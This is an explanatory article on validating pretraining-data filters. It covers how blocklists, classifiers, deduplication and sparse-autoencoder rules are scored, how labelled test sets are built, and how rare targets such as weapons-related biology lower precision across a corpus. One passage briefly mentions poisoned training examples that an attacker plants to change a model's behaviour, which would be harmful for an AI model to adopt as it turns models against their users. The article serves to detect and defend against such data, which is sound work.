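# Validating Pretraining Data Filters: Error Rates, Held-Out Transfer and Effects on the Trained Model

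## What corpus filters do and how their mistakes are counted

A language model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, the long first stage of training, when it learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of documents called the pretraining corpus. Much of the corpus usually comes from web crawls, above all Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Developers add computer code, scientific papers and books. They measure the corpus in tokens, the words and word fragments that a model reads. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a corpus whose web data began as 245 billion pages. Removing exact copies left 97 billion documents. After much more filtering, and with code and scientific documents added, the finished corpus held 13.7 trillion unique tokens. People could not sort through that much text by hand, so developers use programs called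 corpus filters to decide what stays.

Filters remove some text because it is dangerous. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records that several AI companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. A model that never saw the relevant papers should be harder to misuse for this purpose. OpenAI says it filtered hazardous biosecurity text out of the training data of its open-weight model, according to Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025). Filters remove far more text because it is of poor quality, such as spam, broken pages and lists of links. They also remove a great deal of duplicate text, which reduces memorisation and makes the corpus more varied, according to *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024).

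Filtering happens before training, so mistakes are hard to correct. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that a bad filter may only be discovered at the end of a long training run, and that fixing the problem may mean training again from scratch. Patching the finished model works less well because knowledge is hard to remove once a model has learned it. Filters can also remove useful text. Reflection AI applied a widely used set of quality rules, at their usual settings, to technical web text it had decided to keep, and found that the rules would have removed 80–88% of the tokens in mathematics, code and science, about 1.8 trillion in all.

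Most developers publish little about this. The researcher Stella Biderman told Fortune that private companies have the resources for such studies but withhold details of their pretraining because of competition and copyright concerns. The public evidence therefore comes largely from a fairly small number of open projects.

### Four kinds of filter

A blocklist is a list of words or phrases whose presence flags a document. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, built one to keep biology text related to weapons risks out of the training data of a 6.9-billion-parameter model. They had a language model extract technical terms from about 15,000 papers in the target class, and kept the 6,178 terms that were much more typical of those papers than of general biology. A document was flagged if it contained two or more of the terms, and about 8% of the pretraining documents did.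 Looking up strings needs no neural network, so a blocklist takes little compute even on a large corpus. But it ignores context, so it can flag a news story about an outbreak that shares vocabulary with a laboratory protocol. Word lists can also be used to choose which documents to keep. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) describes a filter that keeps a page only if it contains at least two occurrences of very common English words such as "the" and "of". The filter kept about half of the paper's Common Crawl sample.

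A trained classifier is a model, usually a small one, that gives each document a score. Developers show it examples labelled by people or a larger language model, and it learns which patterns separate the target class from everything else. They then choose a threshold and remove every document that scores above it. Classifiers vary greatly in how much computation they need. FastText, a popular tool, uses little more than words and word pairs and can run over a whole corpus. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found that their most accurate classifier, a large model given written instructions about what counts as harmful, needed too much computation to run on every document, so they scanned the corpus with a much smaller model. Chaining filters also saves computation. In one version of their pipeline, O'Brien and colleagues ran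 a classifier only on the documents that the blocklist had flagged, and the filtering took less than 1% of the computation that training did.

Deduplication differs from other filtering decisions because whether a document is a duplicate depends on the rest of the corpus. The filter should keep one copy and remove the others. To find exact copies, a program computes a short fingerprint of each text and drops any document whose fingerprint matches an earlier one. This step cut Reflection AI's 245 billion pages to 97 billion. Finding near-duplicates, such as one press release on fifty sites with fifty different footers, requires a measure of similarity and a cut-off. Comparing every pair among billions of documents is infeasible, so programs use shortcuts such as MinHash, which estimates the overlap between two texts from small samples of each. In the English and technical parts of Reflection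 AI's web text, this second pass removed another 53% of the tokens.

Sparse-feature rules are the newest of the four and rely on a language model's activations, the long list of numbers it uses to represent each token internally. A single activation rarely means anything by itself. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that rewrites this list as another list, from which it must be able to rebuild the original. The new list can be longer than the original, as *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) explains, but only a few of its entries may be nonzero at any one time. Under that constraint, the entries, called latents, often correspond to recognisable subjects, and a language model can write a short description of each. A filter rule selects the latents whose descriptions fit the target class and flags the text that activates them.

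In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) built such a rule for medical text, a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They selected 600 medical latents and counted a token as medical if at least two of them were active at four or more standard deviations above their mean. They then spread the label to neighbouring tokens that activated any of the 600 at all, so that the rule would catch "insert the catheter" and not just "catheter". Running the SAE over a full corpus would have taken too much compute, so they labelled a sample with it and trained a linear probe, a very simple classifier, on the result. They also chose a probe because other groups had found evidence that SAEs classify text less well than simple probes do.

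### Counting the mistakes

Let "positive" mean flagged for removal. Each decision then has one of four outcomes:

- True positive (TP): the filter removes a document that belongs to the target class.
- False positive (FP): it removes a document that does not.
- False negative (FN): it lets a target document through.
- True negative (TN): it keeps a document that it should keep.

The usual measures are ratios of these counts:

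- Precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of removed documents that belong to the target class.
- Recall = TP / (TP + FN), the share of the target class that the filter removes. The false-negative rate is one minus this.
- False-positive rate = FP / (FP + TN), the share of all non-target documents that the filter wrongly removes.
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), an average that stays low if either ingredient is low.

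In this invented example, a developer tests a classifier at three thresholds on 1,000 documents, 100 of which belong to the target class.

| | High threshold | Middle threshold | Low threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target documents removed (TP) | 55 | 80 | 95 |
| Target documents kept (FN) | 45 | 20 | 5 |
| Other documents removed (FP) | 5 | 40 | 135 |
| Other documents kept (TN) | 895 | 860 | 765 |
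| Precision | 92% | 67% | 41% |
| Recall | 55% | 80% | 95% |
| False-positive rate | 0.6% | 4.4% | 15% |
| F1 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.58 |

At the middle threshold the filter removes 120 documents. Of these, 80 belong to the target class, so precision is 80/120, or 67%. It has caught 80 of the 100 target documents, for a recall of 80%, and has wrongly removed 40 of the 900 others, a false-positive rate of 4.4%. F1 works out at 2 × 0.67 × 0.80 / (0.67 + 0.80), or 0.73. Plain accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, comes to 94%. That sounds good until one notices that a filter which removed nothing would score 90%. (In a real corpus the target class is often much rarer than one document in ten, and precision then drops sharply even if recall and the false-positive rate hold steady.)

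The three columns use the same classifier and scores and differ only in the threshold. Lowering it from the middle setting catches 15 more target documents but also removes 95 more good ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a missed document does, which none of the listed formulas measure. F1, which equals 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), gives equal weight to documents wrongly removed and documents wrongly kept. That may be about right for spam, but it is hard to defend for weapons-related text, and several projects have moved away from it. *DETER* (2026), which also uses medicine as its test case, reports that 15% of medical documents would have stayed in the corpus at the threshold with the best F1. Its filtering baseline instead removes the highest-scoring documents until they make up 20% of all tokens. O'Brien and colleagues set their classifier's threshold at 0.0105 on a scale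 from 0 to 1, which removed about 5% of the documents from the final stage of training, compared with 2% at a threshold of 0.5.

Their blocklist misses few of the documents it is meant to catch, but it also flags many harmless ones. On a test set of scientific papers and rewritten versions of them, it had a recall of 98% and a precision of only 58%. A filter's precision always depends on the documents it is tested on, and the blocklist's fell to 44% once the test set also included ordinary web pages. These pages came from a pool that the blocklist had already flagged, so every harmless page among them was bound to count as a false positive.

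Sometimes it helps to judge a classifier's scores without choosing a threshold. The ROC curve plots recall against the false-positive rate at every possible threshold, and the area under it (ROC-AUC, or AUC) summarizes the curve in one number. The AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen target document scores higher than a randomly chosen non-target one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Connecting the points from the table's three columns with straight lines gives an AUC of about 0.95, even though the classifier removes more good documents than bad ones at its low threshold.

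A model can score poorly at labelling documents and still rank them well. In *Judging Quality Across Languages* (2025), several language models sorted documents into six quality classes. Gemma-3-27B-IT had one of the worst F1 scores because it tended to pick the wrong class, yet it ranked the documents in nearly the same order as human annotators did. Filtering requires only a ranking and a cutoff, so this fault is fairly harmless.

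Papers on quality filtering tend to treat good text as the positive class, which can mislead anyone comparing published figures. By that convention, the middle column of the table has a precision of 98% (860 of the 880 documents kept are good) and a recall of 96%. Swapping the classes changes precision, recall and F1, but leaves AUC the same if the scores are also reversed.

### Labels or models

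The measures so far compare a filter's decisions with labels. Developers can also judge a filter by training a model on the data it keeps and testing that model. The cleanest version uses paired runs, in which two models are trained alike except that one sees filtered data. Both models then take a target evaluation, which tests the ability the filter should remove, and retained evaluations, which test abilities it should leave intact. Chen and colleagues used this method to test a filter for text on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. At their chosen threshold, accuracy on a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing earns 25%, so filtering removed about a third of the model's above-chance accuracy. Scores on ordinary benchmarks showed no significant drop. Such results are much closer to what a developer wants to know than agreement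 with labels is, but each one requires a training run.

The two standards don't always agree. The classifier that Chen and colleagues could not run on the whole corpus had the best F1 on their labelled test documents, 0.96 against 0.94 for the small one. But when they added it to the small one as a further step, the resulting filter slightly raised the model's hazardous knowledge instead of reducing it. They tentatively suggest that this happened because language models had written the test documents, and real web pages look different.

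An unrepresentative test set does not fully explain the mismatch, because Li and colleagues found a similar one on real pages. They had 16 AI students and professors judge about 500 documents for their usefulness in training, and compared several quality filters with the majority verdicts. The filter that agreed best with the humans, with an AUC of about 82%, produced a model that scored roughly 28.5% on their main set of benchmarks. Several fastText filters produced models that scored above 31%, although no fastText filter had an AUC above about 73%. *When Audit Quality Fails to Predict Downstream Utility* (2026) reports a similar mismatch for five methods of selecting synthetic training examples in African languages. The rank correlation between judged label correctness and the final model's score was 0.10, though five methods are too few to estimate it precisely.

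The likeliest reason is that a label records what a text is about, or how good it looks, while training depends on what a model learns from it. Rathi and Radford are explicit that their classifier looks for medical knowledge only as a proxy for text that builds medical ability. Some of what it flags will have no influence on that ability, and some influential text contains no medical knowledge to flag. Quality has the same problem. Mohri and colleagues trained models on a small sample of Common Crawl and on five filtered versions of it, and found that sufficiently large models, trained for long enough, did best on the unfiltered sample. They even gained from extra pages whose words had been put in random order. An annotator who called those pages junk would be right, and removing them would still make the model worse. (This is a result about very large training budgets. By their extrapolation,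 the whole of Common Crawl might beat its filtered version at around 10^30 operations, which is on the order of 300,000 times what the Beam model's pretraining took, by the usual rule of thumb.)

Each label also applies to a single document, but a model learns from the whole collection. Li and colleagues suspect that human curators choose documents that are individually fine but too similar to one another. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) reports that classifier-based quality filters raise benchmark scores, but not because the text they keep is closer to the high-quality examples that defined the target. In some cases, training on the filtered text worked better than training on those examples.

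Label scores are still useful. Reflection AI compared four quality classifiers on three labelled tests, and its own came first on all of them. It then trained models on data that the classifiers had ranked, and the order was the same. Models trained on data ranked by its classifier reached a given level of performance with about a quarter less computation than those that used the older fastText classifier from DataComp-LM. The company treated the training runs as the main test and the labels as a quicker substitute to check against them, which seems right. Label scores can help researchers rule out a very poor filter early and see where a decent one goes wrong, but researchers should not use them to choose between two decent filters until someone has shown that the scores predict the effect on a model.

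Validation therefore starts with the steps that take few resources. A developer defines the target class, labels a test set, estimates error rates for the whole corpus, where the target may be very rare, and then tries the filter on sources, formats and languages that weren't used to build it. Deduplication and sparse-feature rules need their own forms of these checks, and annotators disagree about the labels for quality and toxicity filters. The developer then does paired training runs and examines how many missed documents are enough for a model to learn the material anyway. These results help separate the checks that work for every kind of filter from those that suit only one.

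## Defining the target and building labelled test sets

Precision and recall are meaningful only if the target class is defined, and "remove dangerous biology" is too vague to define it. One labeller will mark a history of smallpox eradication as dangerous because it is about smallpox, while another will mark it as safe because nobody could misuse it. The filter's measured precision will then depend on who labelled the test set. The builder of a test set therefore has to write a definition first, then check that two people who read it assign the same labels.

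### Writing the definition

Developers have good reason to keep their exact criteria for dangerous subjects private. O'Brien and colleagues published the instructions they gave to their model labeller, but blacked out the list of topics. The fullest public example concerns medicine, used as a harmless stand-in for dangerous subjects. In *DETER*, a document counts as medical if its subject is, for instance, symptoms and treatments, drug research, human anatomy or human disease. *DETER* also lists related subjects that do not count, including cosmetic surgery, health policy, psychiatry, epidemiology and pregnancy. Readers may well disagree with some of these exclusions, but they can see that the reported recall leaves these subjects out, so a psychiatry textbook that passes the filter does not count as a false negative.

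Under the instructions, the labeller also judges a document by its subject, not its vocabulary, so an article on hospital funding stays out of the target class however many clinical terms it contains. The labeller picks one of five classes (medical, veterinary, molecular biology, organismal biology, other) instead of answering yes or no, and only the medical class is the target. A paper on cattle disease therefore clearly belongs in the veterinary class.

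Some filter targets cannot be defined by subject alone. *Towards Safer Pretraining* (Mendu, Yenala et al., 2025) sorts web pages on five kinds of harm into safe, topical and toxic. A topical page discusses a harm neutrally, as a clinical guideline on eating disorders does, while a toxic page promotes the harm or teaches it. Its filter should remove only the toxic pages. This distinction works less well for weapons-related biology, where a well-meant virology paper can help an attacker as much as a malicious one, so the definition has to depend on the level of knowledge. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan et al., 2024) contains 4,157 multiple-choice questions on knowledge relevant to biological, chemical and cyber weapons. It distinguishes three levels: general science, which a model should keep; expert-level material that is a step towards a weapon; and weapons instructions. The questions cover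 only the second level, because a public test of the third would itself help attackers.

No definition settles every document, so it also needs a default label for unclear cases. O'Brien and colleagues told their labeller to mark borderline texts as target, and to lean towards that label for technical text about COVID. This is sensible when missing a target document does more harm than removing a document needlessly. It also means that removing a borderline text no longer counts as an error in the test.

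O'Brien and colleagues took as their target the papers that Li, Pan and colleagues had used to write the biology questions, rather than drawing the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable knowledge themselves. This defines unacceptable knowledge by example, and the examples may not cover all of it. *SHRED* (2026) reports a check of whether keywords from the correct answers appear anywhere in the corresponding collection of target texts. In biology 92.9% of the questions had at least one match, but in cybersecurity only 46.1% did, and many of the matches were coincidences. It concludes that a substantial share of the questions rests on knowledge from outside the collections. A filter could therefore catch every paper in such a label set and still leave the answers in the corpus.

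### Measuring agreement

The obvious way to compare two labellers is to count how often they agree, but this misleads when most documents are plainly outside the target class. Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by luck:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of items on which the labellers agree, and p_e is the share expected if each labeller assigned labels at random, at their own usual rates. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

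Suppose two biologists label the same 100 documents. Both mark 15 as target and 75 as not target, and they disagree on the other 10, with each marking five of those as target. They agree on 90% of the documents. Each marked 20 documents as target, so by chance they would both say "target" 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2) and both say "not target" 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8), which makes the chance agreement, p_e, 0.68. Kappa is (0.90 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or 0.69. If they instead both mark only one document as target and 89 as not target, and disagree on 10 as before, they still agree on 90%, but kappa falls to 0.11, and they agree on only one of the eleven documents that either of them marked as target.

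Mendu and colleagues had two specialists label 491 web pages independently and report a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.77. Alpha is a measure related to kappa that also works for more than two labellers. In *HarmThoughts* (2026), eight people in two groups labelled sentences from AI models' reasoning, after a screening test focused on easily confused pairs of labels. The groups reached 0.74 and 0.80 on Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for several labellers. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) reports only 0.55 for judgements of whether a prompt is harmful. Its prompts were ones that a strong safety classifier had got wrong, so the low agreement need not mean the labelling was careless. When the researchers replaced the dataset's original labels with the new human ones, the average F1 of their classifiers rose from 0.800 to 0.811.

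Kappas are therefore only comparable between sets of similar difficulty. A builder can raise kappa by leaving out documents that are hard to label, but those are the ones most worth testing. It is better to use the disagreements to repair the definition, as both Mendu and colleagues and the *HarmThoughts* team did, and then measure agreement again on fresh documents, because labellers will agree about the ones they have just discussed. Even then, a high kappa doesn't rule out a shared mistake. *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026), a study of harmful posts about US elections, found that crowd workers' demographics measurably affected their labels.

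### Experts, language models and synthetic documents

Expert labels are the most trustworthy and by far the most expensive. The WMDP questions cost more than $200,000, or roughly $50 each. At least two experts from different organisations checked every question. Labelling a document should take less work than writing a question, but experts still can't read hundreds of thousands of web pages. They also tend to look where they know the material is, in this case in research papers. A classifier trained on a small set of expert labels can label many more documents. Kulshreshtha, Belfer and colleagues (2021), in *Back-Training excels Self-Training at Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, had three specialists mark whether each of 1,000 questions was about machine learning, then used a classifier trained on their answers to sort 104,000 questions. They estimated its accuracy at 92% by checking 100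 questions.

A language model can label far more documents than people can. *DETER* used an open model to label 50,000 web documents, taking a majority vote over five attempts at each. The model scored an F1 of 0.89 against 300 documents that the researchers had labelled by hand. Repeated votes from one model reduce its random errors but not its systematic ones. Votes from several different models should reduce systematic errors better, and in *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* such a panel outperformed any single model.

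Labelling instructions that work well with one model may also be nearly useless with another. Mendu and colleagues wrote theirs for GPT-4o, which reached an F1 of 0.83 against the experts' labels for toxic pages. With the same instructions, Gemini 2 Flash scored 0.64, Gemma 2 27B scored 0.35, and a Llama model trained on the output of DeepSeek's R1 scored 0.06 because it missed 97% of the toxic pages. The model's name and version are therefore effectively part of the written definition.

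Synthetic documents come with a label attached, since the builder knows what the model was asked to write, and they can fill gaps where real examples are rare. The danger is that they resemble a language model's idea of dangerous text, as Chen and colleagues suspected of their own test set. Rewriting real documents is safer because the content stays real. It accounted for about half of the computation that O'Brien and colleagues spent on filtering, though that was still only 0.4% of what a training run took. (Sparse autoencoders can supply labels too, but Rathi and Radford found theirs "noisy in systematic ways".)

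### The Deep Ignorance label set

O'Brien and colleagues combined all three sources. They began with the WMDP collections, which hold 24,453 target papers and 66,360 papers on general biology, all from the medical database PubMed. They added texts on cybersecurity, economics, physics, chemistry and law as further non-target examples. A Llama model then rewrote each target paper, and each paper in a sample of the general ones, as a lecture, an exam and an article. Finally, a Llama model labelled about 75,000 web documents.

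| Documents | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target: papers | 15,231 | 2,444 | 2,444 |
| Target: rewrites | 45,801 | 7,335 | 7,338 |
| Target: web documents | 6,485 | 1,026 | 1,027 |
| Non-target: papers and similar texts | 59,041 | 7,492 | 7,483 |
| Non-target: rewrites | 18,575 | 5,401 | 5,401 |
| Non-target: web documents | 53,051 | 6,639 | 6,637 |
| Total | 198,184 | 30,337 | 30,330 |

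The classifier learns from the training documents, the builder tunes it on the validation documents, and the test documents are for the final score. (The target papers in the table add up to 20,119. O'Brien and colleagues don't explain what happened to the other 4,334.)

O'Brien and colleagues put all versions of a paper into the same split. A paper and its three rewrites share the same facts, names and figures, so a classifier that has seen one of them has a good chance of recognising the others. Assigning each version at random, with three quarters going to training, would leave 98% of the test versions with at least one other version of the same paper in the training set (1 − 0.25³). The test score would then partly reflect memory and would be a poor measure of performance on unseen papers. They also drew the blocklist's terms only from the training papers, and used the validation set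 to decide how typical of the target class a term had to be.

Ordinary duplicates cause the same leak. A preprint and its journal version, or one news story on twenty sites, can end up on both sides of a split. The remedy is to search the whole pool for near-duplicates first, for example with MinHash, and then assign each cluster to a single split. Anything derived from the documents should be created after the split. *Does Unlearning Survive Collaboration?* (2026), which uses 900 of the same target papers, divides them into training and validation sets before generating questions from them and removing duplicates. If it had pooled the questions and then split them, questions about one paper could have ended up in both sets.

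The main weakness of the set, which O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge, is that it consists almost entirely of scientific papers. The same knowledge could appear in lecture transcripts, news articles or exam questions, and classifiers trained on the set may struggle with these other kinds of text. The rewrites and web documents were meant to help, but they probably solve only part of the problem. The model was instructed to keep all technical terms and figures in the lectures and articles, so a blocklist will match mostly the same terms in a rewritten paper as in the original. Real lecturers and journalists leave out many of these terms and figures.

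The blocklist selected all of the web documents, so they can't be used to measure what it misses. Adding them to the test set raised its recall from 98.02% to 98.21%, but this isn't evidence that it works well on unfamiliar text. All 1,027 new target documents were bound to count as catches, and the number of missed documents works out at about 194 with or without them. Measuring the blocklist's misses on the web would require labelling pages from the 92% of the corpus that it let through.

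### Hard negatives

Hard negatives are documents outside the target class that closely resemble it. Without them, almost any filter looks precise. Before the builders added web documents, the blocklist's test set held 9,782 target documents and 12,884 others, largely general biology papers and rewrites of them. A recall of 98% and a precision of 58% imply that the blocklist flagged about 6,900 of those others, or 53%. In the pretraining corpus, it flagged only 8.4% of documents. If the builders had used 12,884 random web pages as their non-target examples, the same blocklist would have flagged at most about 1,100 of them, and its precision would have been about 90%.

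Even this set probably lacks the hardest cases. Li, Pan and colleagues excluded general biology papers that contained keywords tied to their biosecurity topics. This keeps dangerous papers out of the non-target class, but it also removes harmless papers that share the vocabulary, the ones a filter is most likely to misclassify. They did not publish the keywords, so outsiders can't tell which papers are missing.

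Mendu and colleagues searched for such cases by running a deliberately over-inclusive prompt on a million random web pages, which left about 50,000 candidates. They sampled most of their 491 pages from these candidates, across topics. Topical labels outnumber toxic ones, 211 to 167. The most difficult pages were those that reported hateful statements without endorsing them.

Builders can also read what a filter removes. O'Brien and colleagues' filter removed, for example, a story about oil prices during the Omicron wave and an encyclopedia entry on a basketball tournament that the pandemic cut short. Pages like these belong in the next version of the filter's training set, with others of the same kind held out for the test set.

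### Circular validation

Validation becomes circular when the same classifier or labeller supplies both the filter's training labels and the test labels. Mendu and colleagues used a GPT-4o prompt to label millions of web pages, then trained a small classifier called HarmFormer on a selection of them. HarmFormer scored an F1 of 0.85 on test pages labelled by the same prompt. The prompt's own F1 against human experts was 0.83, so the 0.85 measures how well HarmFormer reproduces the prompt's labels rather than how accurate it is. Both can misclassify neutral reporting as toxic, and any mistake they share counts as correct on this test. HarmFormer's F1 was 0.73 on an outside set with human labels, though some of the drop may be because those texts are much shorter than web pages. Mendu and colleagues don't report HarmFormer's score on the 491 expert-labelled pages, which would have helped to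 separate the effect of text length from that of the change in labeller.

*DETER* has a milder version of the problem, because the same model labelled both the training and test documents for its classifier. The paper reports that the filter removes 99% of medical documents, but this is 99% of the documents that the model labelled medical. The 300 hand-labelled documents are a useful but small outside check on that model.

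The paper's stated limitation concerns a later step, the evaluation of the trained models. The researchers measured how well each model predicted held-out medical and general web pages, and used the filter's own classifier to sort those pages. If the classifier mistakes nurses' memoirs for medical text, the memoirs disappear from both the training data and the general test pages, so the test can't detect the damage. If it fails to recognise some kind of medical page, the model trains on those pages and the evaluation treats them as general text. The authors acknowledge that the two selections may share the same errors, and partly make up for this with material that their classifier did not sort, including PubMed papers, medical exam questions, and biology preprints grouped by the subject each preprint's authors had chosen. Most builders could do something similar, since a few hundred documents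 chosen and labelled without the filter or its labeller are enough to expose a large shared error.

### What to record before tuning

Once builders have seen test scores, every choice described so far becomes a way to improve them. Mendu and colleagues write that they refined their prompt to do better on the 491 pages, the same set on which they report its results. They also mention a separate development set, but 0.83 may still be slightly generous. A dated record, made before anyone tunes the filter, makes this kind of drift visible. It should cover at least the following:

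- The definition, with its exclusions, its default for borderline cases, and the unit it applies to. O'Brien and colleagues' classifier reads long documents in chunks and removes the whole document if any chunk crosses the threshold. A labeller who goes by the main subject would pass a long report with one alarming page, and the classifier would remove it.
- The origin of every document and label, including the model version and instructions where a model did the labelling, and whether any filter helped to select the document.
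- The agreement between labellers, and which documents they were labelling when they reached it.
- The rule for grouping duplicates and rewrites, and the split that each group went to.
- The rule for choosing the threshold. For *DETER*'s classifier, the researchers first took the value with the best F1 on the development documents and applied it unchanged to the test documents. A builder who cares more about misses could instead fix a minimum recall in advance.

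The builders should not use the test set until they have settled on a threshold. If they change the filter after seeing the result, they need new test documents.

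## Estimating error rates across the whole corpus

Target documents make up 36% of the full test set that O'Brien and colleagues built, but they may make up 1% of a web corpus, or far less. Most of the text that a filter removes from the corpus can therefore be harmless, even if the filter does well on the test set.

### Precision depends on how rare the target is

Call the number of documents N, the prevalence π, the recall r and the false-positive rate f. The corpus contains πN target documents, and the filter removes rπN of them. It also contains (1 − π)N other documents, and the filter removes f(1 − π)N of those. Precision is the correct removals divided by all removals. N appears in every term, so it cancels:

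precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

Suppose a corpus has 400 million documents, about as many as O'Brien and colleagues used for pretraining, and 0.1% of its documents belong to the target class. Suppose also that the filter has a recall of 98% and a false-positive rate of 1%.

- There are 400,000 target documents. The filter removes 392,000 of them and misses 8,000.
- There are 399.6 million other documents. The filter removes 1% of them, or about 4 million.
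- Precision is 392,000 out of roughly 4.39 million, or 9%.

So about ten of every eleven removed documents are harmless, even though both error rates look small. Writing precision as odds makes it easier to see why:

precision / (1 − precision) = π / (1 − π) × r / f

The filter affects precision only through the ratio r/f, which is 98 here. The odds that a document belongs to the target class are 1 to 999 for a random document and 98 to 999, or about 1 to 10, for one the filter flags. The table shows the precision of filters with 98% recall at other values.

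| Prevalence | False-positive rate 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 92% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 1% | 50% | 91% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 9% | 50% | 91% |
| 0.01% | 1% | 9% | 50% |

In the example, raising recall from 98% to 100% would increase precision only from 8.9% to 9.1%. The false-positive rate would have to fall tenfold for even half of the removals to be correct.

Whether 9% is bad depends on what the filter is for. The developer in the example loses 1% of the harmless documents, but not a random 1%. If harmless biology makes up 2% of the corpus (8 million documents) and all the wrong removals come from it, the filter deletes half of it. O'Brien and colleagues nevertheless came to think that underfiltering is the more common problem, because their blocklist removed close to a tenth of the data with little effect on most benchmarks. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes a similar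 choice. Its keyword filter for text about AI systems flagged 9.30% of the pretraining documents and 7.88% of those in a later training stage. The researchers accepted low precision to be confident that the filter removed most of the target text, and they considered it unsuitable for production use.

### The same effect in language identification

Google researchers ran into this problem when they tried to collect web text in a thousand languages. Their classifiers picked out text to keep, so a "positive" here is a sentence that the classifier assigns to the wanted language. When precision is low, much of the collected text is in other languages.

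Caswell, Breiner and colleagues (2020), in *Language ID in the Wild*, give an example with 100 billion web pages, of which 10,000 are in the language they want. A classifier with 99% recall and a false-positive rate of 0.01% finds 9,900 of those pages and adds 10 million others. About one page in a thousand is in the right language. The same classifier had a precision of 99% on its development set, where every language had the same amount of text. (By the formula above, that fits a set in which each language makes up about 1% of the text.)

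They also ran a 224-language classifier over a real crawl of about 100 billion documents. Its median F1 on held-out test sets was 96.8%. People who spoke each language, or a close relative of it, then judged random samples of the sentences it had assigned to 17 of the languages. In the median language, only 5.5% of the sentences were in the right language. The figure was 1% for Zhuang and 99% for Divehi, which has its own script.

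Rarity explains only part of this. The classifier also made more errors on web text than on the clean test text. Half of the "Oromo" collection was English sentences that used the word "essay" at least three times, which the classifier mislabeled because the letters "essa" are very common in Oromo. Nigerian Pidgin is so close to English that a classifier confuses the two, and the web has far more English. The calculation assumes that the false-positive rate is the same on the corpus as on the test set. For these languages it was often higher, so the calculation gives a best case.

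Caswell and colleagues recommend that developers report recall and the false-positive rate instead of recall and precision, since precision changes with prevalence. They add in a footnote that the false-positive rate also changes, depending on the mix of non-target text. Only a rate for one kind of text, such as the share of English sentences that the classifier labels as Nigerian Pidgin, is independent of that mix.

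### A false-positive rate needs its negatives

The footnote matters a lot for O'Brien and colleagues' blocklist. They report precision and recall on two test sets but not the false-positive rate, so the last four rows of this table show false-positive rates calculated from their figures.

| | Papers and rewrites only | With web documents added |
|---|---|---|
| Target documents | 9,782 | 10,809 |
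| Other documents | 12,884 | 19,521 |
| Recall (reported) | 98.02% | 98.21% |
| Precision (reported) | 58.28% | 44.02% |
| Target documents flagged (derived) | 9,588 | 10,616 |
| All documents flagged (derived) | 16,452 | 24,115 |
| Other documents flagged (derived) | 6,864 | 13,500 |
| False-positive rate (derived) | 53% | 69% |

Multiplying recall by the number of target documents gives the number of target documents that the blocklist flagged. Dividing that by precision gives the total number of documents it flagged, and subtracting the flagged target documents from this total gives the number of false positives. These counts imply accuracies of 68.9% and 54.9%, close to the 68.75% and 54.73% that the paper reports.

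The rise from 53% to 69% between the two columns comes only from how the builders chose the pages, not from the blocklist getting worse. The second column has 6,636 more false positives than the first, which almost exactly matches the 6,637 harmless web documents that the builders had added from pages the blocklist had already flagged.

On the pretraining corpus, the same blocklist flagged 8.42% of documents, correctly or not. Its false-positive rate there can't be higher than that, and must be lower if the corpus contains any target documents. A language model labelled about 75,000 of the flagged web pages and put 8,538 of them, or 11%, in the target class. If those pages are typical of what the blocklist flags, its precision on the corpus is about 11% and its false-positive rate about 7.5%. Of the 34.5 million pretraining documents it flagged, about 3.9 million would belong to the target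 class and 30.6 million would not. These derived estimates are shaky because O'Brien and colleagues don't say that they drew the pages at random, and they told the labeller to mark borderline pages as target, which probably makes the 11% too high.

The blocklist has a false-positive rate of 53% on biology papers and perhaps 7.5% on the web. The web rate is lower because most web pages have nothing to do with viruses. The blocklist's precision is still lower on the corpus than on either test set, because target documents are much rarer in the corpus.

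A developer can also measure false positives without labelling anything, by running the filter on text known to contain no targets. *TraceGuard* (2026) did this with a filter for poisoned examples, which an attacker plants in training data to change how a model behaves. The filter wrongly removed 5–10% of the examples in clean collections from a single source, and 20% in a clean collection that combined sources. The false positive rate therefore depended on the mix of sources as well as on the filter.

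Measuring a biology filter's false-positive rate on clean text such as court judgments or cookery pages would give little information about its rate on immunology papers. It is better to estimate a separate rate for each large part of the corpus, such as web pages, papers, code and encyclopedia articles, and then average the rates, weighting each by its part's share of the non-target text. If the mixture changes, the developer can redo the average without labelling new documents. Document length also matters for filters like O'Brien and colleagues' classifier, which removes a whole document if any chunk of it scores too high. If each harmless chunk had an independent 1% chance of crossing the threshold, a ten-chunk document would have a 9.6% chance of removal.

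### Auditing the removed documents

All these calculations carry test results over to a corpus. An audit measures the corpus itself. Lawyers face the same task when they search millions of files for evidence and have to show that they found most of it. Webber (2012), in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, sets out the basic design for such searches. In the terms of a corpus filter, the auditor draws one random sample from the removed documents and another from the kept documents, and labels both. The share of targets in each sample, multiplied by the size of the group it came from, estimates how many targets that group holds. Then:

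recall = targets among removed / (targets among removed + targets among kept)

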